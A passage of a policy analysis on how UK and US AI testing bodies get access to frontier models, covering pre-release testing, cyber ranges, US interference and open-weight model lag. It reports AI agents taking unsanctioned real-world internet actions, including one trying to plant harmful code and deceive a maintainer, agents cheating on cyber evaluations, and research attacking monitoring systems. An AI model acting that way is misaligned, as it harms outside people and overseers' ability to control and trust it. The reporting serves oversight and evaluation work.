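The pledge came out of a meeting in May 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let British officials test models before release. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the two sides had agreed on the words "early or priority access" but not on the technical details. Britain asked for the weights, but access could also have meant a copy on government machines secure enough for classified questions, or just a link to a model on the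 company's own servers.

The companies would not consider sharing their weights. The weights were their most valuable property, they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft, and giving them to one government would invite requests from others. Officials then found that they could do the tests they had in mind through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. They also thought staying on good terms with the companies was more important than continuing to ask. The officials who judged that AISI could manage without weights had therefore just failed to get them and had good reason not to ask again. Their judgement may still have been correct for the tests that AISI wanted to run in 2023.

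AISI's testers used a chat interface, so the companies might watch the tests and, some researchers feared, adjust their models to hide unsafe behaviour. TIME describes a compromise in which the companies agreed not to log AISI's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. They would ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, argued that a model able to give detailed help with a harmless virus could do the same with a dangerous one.

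That is a reasonable way to test general laboratory skill. It works less well for testing whether a model contains a particular piece of secret information, and ministers had cited the need to test with secret knowledge as one reason for creating a state institute.

AISI started pre-release testing sometime between October 2023 and February 2024. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, and TIME identified three frontier models that AISI had examined before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Companies didn't necessarily withhold the others, since AISI also tests already-released models. But more than a year after Sunak announced the pledge, companies evidently still granted pre-release testing one model at a time.

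### Access, time and secrecy

In October 2024, AISI used its paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* to ask for a "helpful only" version of each model, which follows instructions but lacks the public version's training to refuse harmful ones. It also wanted to switch safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune models (train them further on chosen examples) through the company's interface. When a model refuses to answer a question about weapons, evaluators learn little about what it knows, and an attacker may find a way around the refusal.

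AISI also asked for regular talks with the company's technical staff, who knew how to get the best performance out of a model and had internal test results against which AISI could check its own. The list did not include weights, but several of the items on it can come only from the developer, whatever models a government owns.

Time was a separate difficulty. AISI described three levels of testing:

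- **Light tests** are automatic. They take a few days to run, and one to two weeks including checks and a report. They may underestimate what a model can do.
- **Standard tests** also take one to two weeks. People design new attacks, look closely at particular successes and failures, and try to draw out more of the model's ability.
- **Elevated tests** take several weeks. They involve full examination by outside experts, and sometimes trials that measure how much better people do a task with the model's help than without it.

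A company that hands over a model two weeks before launch has in effect ruled out the third level. AISI tried to save time by designing its tests and drafting its reports before it received a model. It also considered doing most of the work on an earlier "proxy" version, though it did not yet know how to tell whether a proxy was similar enough to the final model.

AISI and the companies both wanted secrecy. AISI gave code names to the companies and to each testing exercise, and gave access only to named staff. In return, it wanted the companies to guarantee that they would not log its tests. It was still working out how much of its method to disclose. Companies need some detail to trust a finding and fix the fault, but they could prepare for the next test if they knew the whole method.

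The promise not to log matters more when the model runs as an agent. AISI reported in April 2026 that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of the human operators and a timeline of some of the institute's research. If the model behind such an agent runs on a company's servers, whatever the agent discovers passes through them.

The institute publishes only part of its results. In *Our First Year*, a November 2024 post, AISI's director, Ilott, and chief technology officer, Leung, wrote that the institute never endorses a model as safe and cannot publish everything because the results often contain sensitive material. TIME reported that AISI often did not reveal whether a company had acted on its findings. AISI has published some unflattering results, including those of a joint test with the US institute, which found that testers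 could routinely get around a Claude model's safeguards.

Irving told TIME that AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid when everything was voluntary. There is no evidence that AISI has softened a finding to stay on good terms with a company, but outsiders would have trouble detecting this because so many of the findings are private.

### Has AISI ever held a closed model?

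There is no public record of AISI holding the weights of a closed frontier model. In January 2025, TIME reported that AISI lacked the infrastructure, expertise and access to study such weights for dangers. Irving said that some of the experiments needed for more confidence could be done only at the companies, at least with the access AISI had at the time. He also said, "We will ask again, more intensely, if we need that access in the future."

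Later evidence suggests that the companies still host the models, at least some of the time. Availability problems forced AISI to replace the preview of Claude Opus 4.5 in part of its sabotage study, which an institute with its own copy could have avoided. By 2026, AISI's status as a trusted testing partner allowed it to switch off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. It could therefore control some of a model's settings, but the company still held the model itself. A research partnership with Google DeepMind, which AISI described at the end of 2025, covers shared access to data and joint publications.

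AISI has tested several open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. In July 2026, it published a joint assessment with its US counterpart of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Open-weight models are also the natural subjects for "white box control", which uses a model's internal activity to help keep it in check and which AISI has worked on since at least 2025.

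AISI has not made clear which of these models, if any, it runs on Isambard-AI. The founding paper promised the institute priority use of the machine but did not name a model to run on it, and an evaluator can also test an open-weight model through a commercial host. AISI seems to have much of what it needs to run its own model, including a claim on public chips and staff who know how to work with weights, but it has not announced that it keeps a model for evaluating others.

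### Testing hackers with borrowed models

AISI's best-known tests of 2026 concern hacking. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, and tells an AI agent to break into them. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. In April, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public, on this range, and the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish one of AISI's multi-step attacks.

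A newer version of Mythos succeeded in six of ten attempts on The Last Ones in May, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Safety News*, a secondary account that marks its figures as provisional. The same account reports that Mythos completed a simulated attack on industrial controls about three times in ten, a first for any frontier model. Ten attempts are very few for measuring the improvement on The Last Ones from three successes to six. If both versions really succeeded 45% of the time, a gap of at least three successes would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. Finishing the attack at all was more informative than the improvement.

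Ranges soon became too easy, so AISI built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company with sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the results AISI published on 1 December. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

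AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and expected it to stay difficult for some time. RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026) reported that the models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI also said that both models had carried out original security research by themselves, which it had not seen before.

The experiment had important limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automatic protection but no human defenders, no real users and none of the cloud services on which most companies rely. A configuration mistake in the range also gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. AISI regards the results as a minimum measure of what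 the models can do, because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve their performance.

AISI could not have run these tests without the companies. OpenAI said that AISI had used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report. The public version has stricter protections against high-risk hacking requests. As an ordinary customer, AISI would probably have learned more about those protections than about the model's underlying hacking ability. TRT Haber also reported that AISI had shared the findings with Prime Minister Andy Burnham before he spoke that Monday about keeping AI under human control. This gave the government the early warning that ministers had wanted in 2023.

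### The July 2026 incident

The same freedom to remove safeguards contributed to a serious failure. In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

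Some of the actions targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and to deceive the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' filters in order to measure what the models could do at their best, so the agents had not broken out of a sealed environment. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made it appear to the agent that it could not succeed within the limits of the task. AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

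AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It also suspended its staff's access to the most capable models. It promised tighter control of internet access, monitoring that could block an action during a test, and better checks that agents could solve their tasks as intended. On 1 October AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained, followed later that month by a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

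In a separate evaluation, AISI studied similar behaviour entirely inside a simulation, which let it compare models without putting anyone outside the laboratory at risk. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Having its own models would not have made AISI's July test safer, because the main faults were in the test environment and AISI would still have had to contain the agents. It might have helped with the investigation. AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and the models' internal activity might contain evidence about this. However, AISI would have needed the weights of Mythos 5 to look for that evidence. A different model on government computers could have read the transcripts of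 the runs but not provided evidence from Mythos 5's internal activity.

### How the White House interrupted British testing

In early September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to expand access to partners at home and abroad.

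The reason became clearer on 24 September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarised reports by Politico and Bloomberg that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior US official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model.

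Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days before the report, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the US request to these launches and called the request the second blow to AISI that month.

The White House had formally asked only for a delay, but AISI's standard tests take one to two weeks and its deepest tests take longer, so a short delay can use up all the time before a launch. Once a model is public, AISI can still test it as any customer would, but it needs the company's permission to remove the safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so AISI could not get even customer access.

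On 11 October, about a month after the first report of a missing model, Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, citing The Telegraph, that the White House had reversed the restriction. AISI's pre-release work on GPT-6.2 Astra supports this, at least for OpenAI, which released the model in November. It is less clear whether Anthropic has resumed sending AISI its most capable models, or whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

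AISI's access may have been interrupted before then. Stan noted a Bloomberg report that the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. If the order ever kept Mythos 5 from AISI, it no longer did by late July, when the institute was running the model with its filters off.

In the September episode, a foreign government intervened, and at least Anthropic appears to have complied. AISI had not quarrelled with Anthropic or OpenAI, and neither company is known to have wanted to end the relationship. The companies' contracts might cover a dispute between them and AISI, but better terms would give AISI little protection against a request from a company's own government.

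### Money without new powers

Britain responded to the year's events with more funding. On 24 October the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI as part of its budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The wider package included a £100 million AI laboratory for detecting and tracking biological threats. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would support the biosecurity work with up to £200 million in credits for their models.

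Those credits are worth up to twice as much as the laboratory's announced funding. They would also give the laboratory the arrangement that Adan and colleagues count as partial control at most. None of the announced measures was a government-held model for testing other systems. A month after the White House showed how easily AISI could lose access, the government was preparing to depend on the same two companies for another security task.

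AISI's legal position has changed less than its budget. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. They called this a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. In August 2026 Shepparton News still described its access as resting on voluntary agreements. In October AISI's website called it a directorate of the science department, and the page carrying de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) described it as a research organisation within that department. Neither description suggests that the plan had become law by the end of November 2026.

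Pressure to settle the question is growing. In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew louder. On 30 November, Burnham said the world had reached a tipping point with AI. According to RFJ, he hopes to reach a global agreement on AI when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

### Does this record support a state model?

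AISI's achievements are a good argument against spending money on a government-held model. It has tested unreleased models from the leading companies, often with fewer safeguards than the public version, and its findings have reached the prime minister. Its access now extends beyond finished products. In July 2026 it described its attacks on the internal monitoring systems that frontier companies use to watch their own AI. A government-held model would not have provided any of this, and AISI might reasonably prefer to spend the money on test ranges, since its hardest one lasted only one round of testing.

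Most of the cyber tests also had a clear measure of success, which was whether the agent gained control of the target network. AISI therefore needs no second AI to judge the outcome, but it does need help finding out how the agent achieved it. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and its investigators used automatic scanning alongside expert reading to check the 122 runs from the incident. A single Zero Energy run consumed tens of millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, far more than people could read closely. An examining model is therefore useful even when success is easy to score, and the case for owning one becomes stronger as runs get longer.

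The argument that access can be revoked is also strong, but in September it applied mainly to the systems under test. A British government model could have kept working through the month and examined any system AISI already had, but ministers could not have used it to find out what Mythos 5.1 could do. Reliable access to the next such model would require an agreement with Washington or some leverage over companies that want to sell in Britain.

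Ownership would protect AISI against a different loss, that of access to the models it uses to examine other systems. Those models have come from the same American companies, and if the companies reserve their best models for American customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, AISI may have to examine new systems with older models. None of the September reports mentions AISI losing an examining model it was already using. How much protection a model of its own would give depends on how good it is compared with the ones AISI can still borrow.

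## What has the US institute's experience shown?

By May 2026 the US testing centre had agreements with five leading AI developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations. By November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing most of its results, and the White House had given the leading role in reviewing the most capable models to the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spy agency. The pressure on the centre came from its own government. No AI company is known to have cut off the centre's access in those months.

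### Two years of voluntary agreements

The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, created within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In August 2024 it announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements to the companies.

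President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office, but the institute survived. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* quoted his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but judged that the body would keep more or less the same main role, making voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models.

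CAISI's task list, reproduced in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, awkwardly required it both to test American AI for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, objected that a body meant to work with academics and civil society had become "industry's primary point of contact". She added that civil society had struggled to be heard under Biden too.

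On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest official account of the centre's access. CAISI can test models before release and study them afterwards, and developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI has completed 40 or more evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, though NIST did not say how many of the evaluations covered such models.

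The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where American testers could ask the secret questions that AISI's testers had agreed to avoid. Someone would first have to copy the model onto machines cleared for secret information. NIST did not disclose who owns those machines, whether the centre ever handles the weights, or what happens to the copy after the test.

NIST also announced the agreements without disclosing how many days of access a company must give, whether it can object to publication, or what happens if it stops cooperating. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the testing. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the centre's access, which sounds better than AISI's, is better in practice.

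### The executive order of June 2026

Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that a software trade group welcomed the May agreements and called CAISI the right place in government for this work. Four weeks later, Trump gave much of the work to others.

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May. Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that he postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The order he signed on 2 June cut the government's preview of new models from 90 days to 30. In the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey called the order "a minor win for the tech industry", though he found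 it otherwise much like the earlier drafts.

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is the official text of the order, number 14409. It provides for a review in four steps:

1. A group of agencies develops a classified benchmark for AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director then decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
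2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building falls into that category.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get the model early, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

Every step is voluntary for developers, and the order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. A company may offer any period up to 30 days. The full 30 days would be long enough for AISI's standard tests and perhaps for one of its deeper ones.

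The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. The government therefore gets access before any ally. The White House's September request to delay AISI's access follows the same sequence, although no public document shows that officials were applying the order.

The order does not mention CAISI. It requires the agencies in charge to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, but only as one of several officials. The centre kept its own agreements and its work on biological and chemical weapons, which the order's benchmark does not cover. But another agency would now set and apply the threshold for hacking, the subject of most official concern in 2026.

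### How Commerce stopped a release without a licensing law

On 12 June, ten days after Trump disclaimed any licensing power under the order, the Commerce Department used a separate power, export controls, to bar Anthropic from giving its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that this forced the company to disable the models entirely that night. The ban applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and the German broadcaster DW reported that it included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

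Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. In a letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that a product will reach people whom the controls are meant to exclude. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, did the evaluation. Lutnick also wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). This is a much vaguer standard than hacking ability, and the June order includes nothing similar.

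DW also reported that the government had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI released the model more widely on 9 July after working with officials.

After these events, a company that declines a voluntary review knows that the Commerce Department can take its product off the market in an evening, with no new law and no finding from the testing centre. That may make companies more willing to hand over their models. But the official who oversees the testing centre can also punish the companies it tests, so a company might suspect that a bad test result or a political quarrel will lead to another ban. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon when the June controls were imposed. There is no public evidence that this dispute led to the controls, but outsiders cannot rule it out without knowing the reasoning behind them.

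### The secret framework

On 4 August the White House met technology companies to go over the finished framework for voluntary reviews. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that the administration would show the framework only to companies taking part.

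Some of its contents leaked the same day. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it applied only to closed models that were state-of-the-art and posed national-security risks, but did not clearly define either condition. During a review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit near-final models. Testing these would avoid AISI's difficulty with early "proxy" versions but leave less time to fix whatever the testers found.

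The companies had marked up a draft of the framework before the meeting, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version. Participants had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The final version had no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents that models caused before release. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

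The best argument for secrecy is the risk of publishing the benchmark. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that a detailed public test of hacking ability could help attackers judge and improve their own systems. Developers might also train their models to do well on it. The June order therefore requires the benchmark to be classified.

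The argument does not extend to the whole framework. Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, accepted that some details must stay secret but saw no reason to hide what counts as a covered model or what criteria the government applies. Without that information, he argued, people could suspect cronyism whether the government approved or blocked a model. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that "secret, voluntary rules" could not govern such an important technology. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) proposed a workable division between public and secret information by asking the administration to explain its standards for limiting access in an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary.

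Secrecy also creates practical problems. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that companies left out of the discussions would not volunteer for a review they knew little about. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) pointed out that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error.

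The companies being reviewed commented on the rules and saw the final version, but independent researchers did neither. The arrangement tightened official control over testing but gave industry more say than the public.

### The centre stops publishing

The centre's output had shrunk by then. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked two White House officials, the National Cyber Director and the head of the science office, to let it resume publishing its evaluations (Office of Senator Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). His choice of recipients suggests that he thought the White House was responsible. His *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had reined in the centre over national-security concerns. It also cited the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, that the centre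 had published at the start of May.

The centre continued some work during the halt. It assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, and worked with AISI on the July test of Kimi K3, but this work had gaps. *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) describes an August letter in which Representative Ro Khanna asked why the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In late November, the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the latest news on the centre's web page.

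The centre's later publicly known evaluations all concern Chinese open-weight models, which it can test without the developer's permission. It had earlier published less welcome findings about American products, including those from a joint test with AISI of a Claude model's safeguards. The public has seen little of what the centre learned from its agreements with five American companies.

Its leadership was unstable at the same time. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and dismissed them within days. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026) cited press reports identifying the director as a former Anthropic researcher. Chris Fall took over that month and resigned in July (Axios, *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). Arvind Raman became acting head while remaining NIST's director, a Commerce spokesperson told CyberScoop. The vacancy cannot have started the halt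 in publishing, since Budd wrote his letter three weeks before Fall resigned.

In September Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and by the end of that month NIST's web page on AI was titled *Super intelligence*. The testing centre then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The task list on the centre's NIST page is almost word for word the 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre is still meant to lead "unclassified evaluations" of national-security risks, while the NSA runs the classified benchmark.

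In early October, Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. A month later, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not name. It relied on two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect staff still at the centre. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

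### Which agencies can run a frontier model?

US government machines already run leading models, but the known examples, OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos and Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, are outside the testing centre. The government was using both models for its own work, and neither is known to have been used to evaluate other AI systems.

More such copies are likely. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a national-security memorandum, NSPM-11. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs agencies to work with companies to make "the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security professionals". It also has the NSA's AI Security Center and the Department of Energy, which owns the national laboratories, work with industry to protect data centres and advanced AI.

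The NSA needs access to frontier models to run its benchmark, and it has long experience of operating secure computers. It is not publicly known whether it keeps any weights. The high-security environments in the leaked framework could be government data centres or guarded machines at the companies. Either way, a copy that testers must give back after 30 days would be of little use as a long-term examining model.

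If the US government decided to give its evaluators their own model, a national laboratory or the NSA could probably host it sooner than CAISI could. The centre would no longer depend on a company for the model it uses to conduct evaluations, but it would depend on another agency for computing time. An agency that works mostly in secret might also restrict what the centre could publish about the tests.

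### A bill to make the centre permanent

No statute establishes the centre, which has made it easy for successive administrations to rename and redirect it. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, to establish the centre in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the centre's current funding, and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

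Obernolte called the amount insufficient. He offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. His broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also included the $100 million. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the draft had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress because most Democrats found its limits on state AI laws too broad.

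A committee approved the narrower bill, but there was no sign by December 2026 that the full House had voted on it. The provisions that Roll Call described concern the centre's existence, name, funding and staff. If passed, they would make the centre harder to abolish, but would not by themselves stop a White House official from delaying a report or a Commerce secretary from dismissing a director.

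### Independence from companies and from politicians

Critics of the new reporting arrangement fear that politics could shape decisions on subjects as serious as biological weapons. Some told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, worried that treating model safety as a national-security matter, handled with executive discretion and secrecy, would overshadow risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

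Others argue that the centre could gain prominence and perhaps money if it were closer to the president. It had $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget by the Associated Press' count, and voluntary agreements that companies could presumably leave. The June export controls showed how much faster a company responds when the administration itself makes a demand. If the centre's warnings reached the president quickly, they might get a dangerous release delayed, which no published report could do by itself.

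So far the drawbacks of this closeness are easier to see than the benefits. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed the centre's findings, but it publishes so little that outsiders cannot check. The promised prominence had also brought no announced increase in funding by the time of the November report. The centre has never been free of politics, since it has belonged to a cabinet department from the start, and NIST openly described the May 2026 agreements as reflecting the Commerce secretary's directives. But in 2026 the public could see much less of the centre's work than before.

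Political control did not free the testing from company influence either, because a company that cannot influence a testing body directly can still lobby the officials above it. Technology leaders reportedly helped to delay the June order, and their companies marked up the framework that outsiders were not allowed to read.

Under Adan and colleagues' conditions for independence, an evaluator must be free from undue influence by infrastructure providers as well as developers. A government that owns the model used for evaluation is itself the infrastructure provider. A US model at Los Alamos or the NSA would have let the centre keep testing during a dispute with any of the five companies. It would not have led to the release of the results that the centre withheld in 2026, and it would have given the officials who controlled the machines another way to decide what the centre could test.

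## How far behind the frontier can an evaluator's model be and still be useful?

A testing body that wanted a model nobody could take away would have to accept a weaker one than the companies keep for themselves. The best open-weight models of 2026 were roughly four to eight months behind the frontier at release, and the best-known government-funded models were probably further behind. Models this far behind are good enough to mark answers against a key, play a customer or pick out suspicious transcripts, but probably not to judge original research or catch a system that deliberately hides what it is doing.

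### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure a model's lag by counting the months between its release and that of the earliest closed model that scored at least as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to an index run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. A model with a short lag can still be much weaker than the best current model if the frontier has recently made a large advance.

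Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open models since January had lagged behind the frontier by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag had been about three months in October 2025. It can be longer for particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its results, lists a lag of six to seven months for hacking in October 2026 and about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

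UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured hacking ability alone and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

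AISI has fewer ranges than short tasks, so it treats the second result as weaker evidence. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going. An examiner that has to follow a very long transcript might have the latter problem too. AISI warned that its results support no conclusions about other capabilities. The results also do not predict whether open models will match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

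The US centre found a longer lag when it used tests that developers could not have trained for. In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, whereas the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report implied about two. CAISI had committed to its set of tests beforehand, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. One was PortBench, a private test of rewriting a program in another programming language, on which V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, similarly concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

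In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag for the newer model, six months overall and four on hacking. CAISI has not published an overall estimate since.

Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, objects that a few benchmarks such as PortBench have a huge effect on CAISI's overall score, and that CAISI and Epoch both test models with simple software instead of the coding tools the models were trained to use. A November test by the security firm A Security gives the second objection some support. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, the firm ran each model in the firm's own system of four cooperating agents to find faults planted in new web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them per run, more than any of five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The firm tested no Anthropic models,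 but the result shows that an open model with the right software can lead at a narrow task.

The lag may now be growing. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an estimated lag of up to nine months for Chinese models, citing tighter US rules on renting chips and new defences against distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, and the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47.

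### How good are the models governments have paid for?

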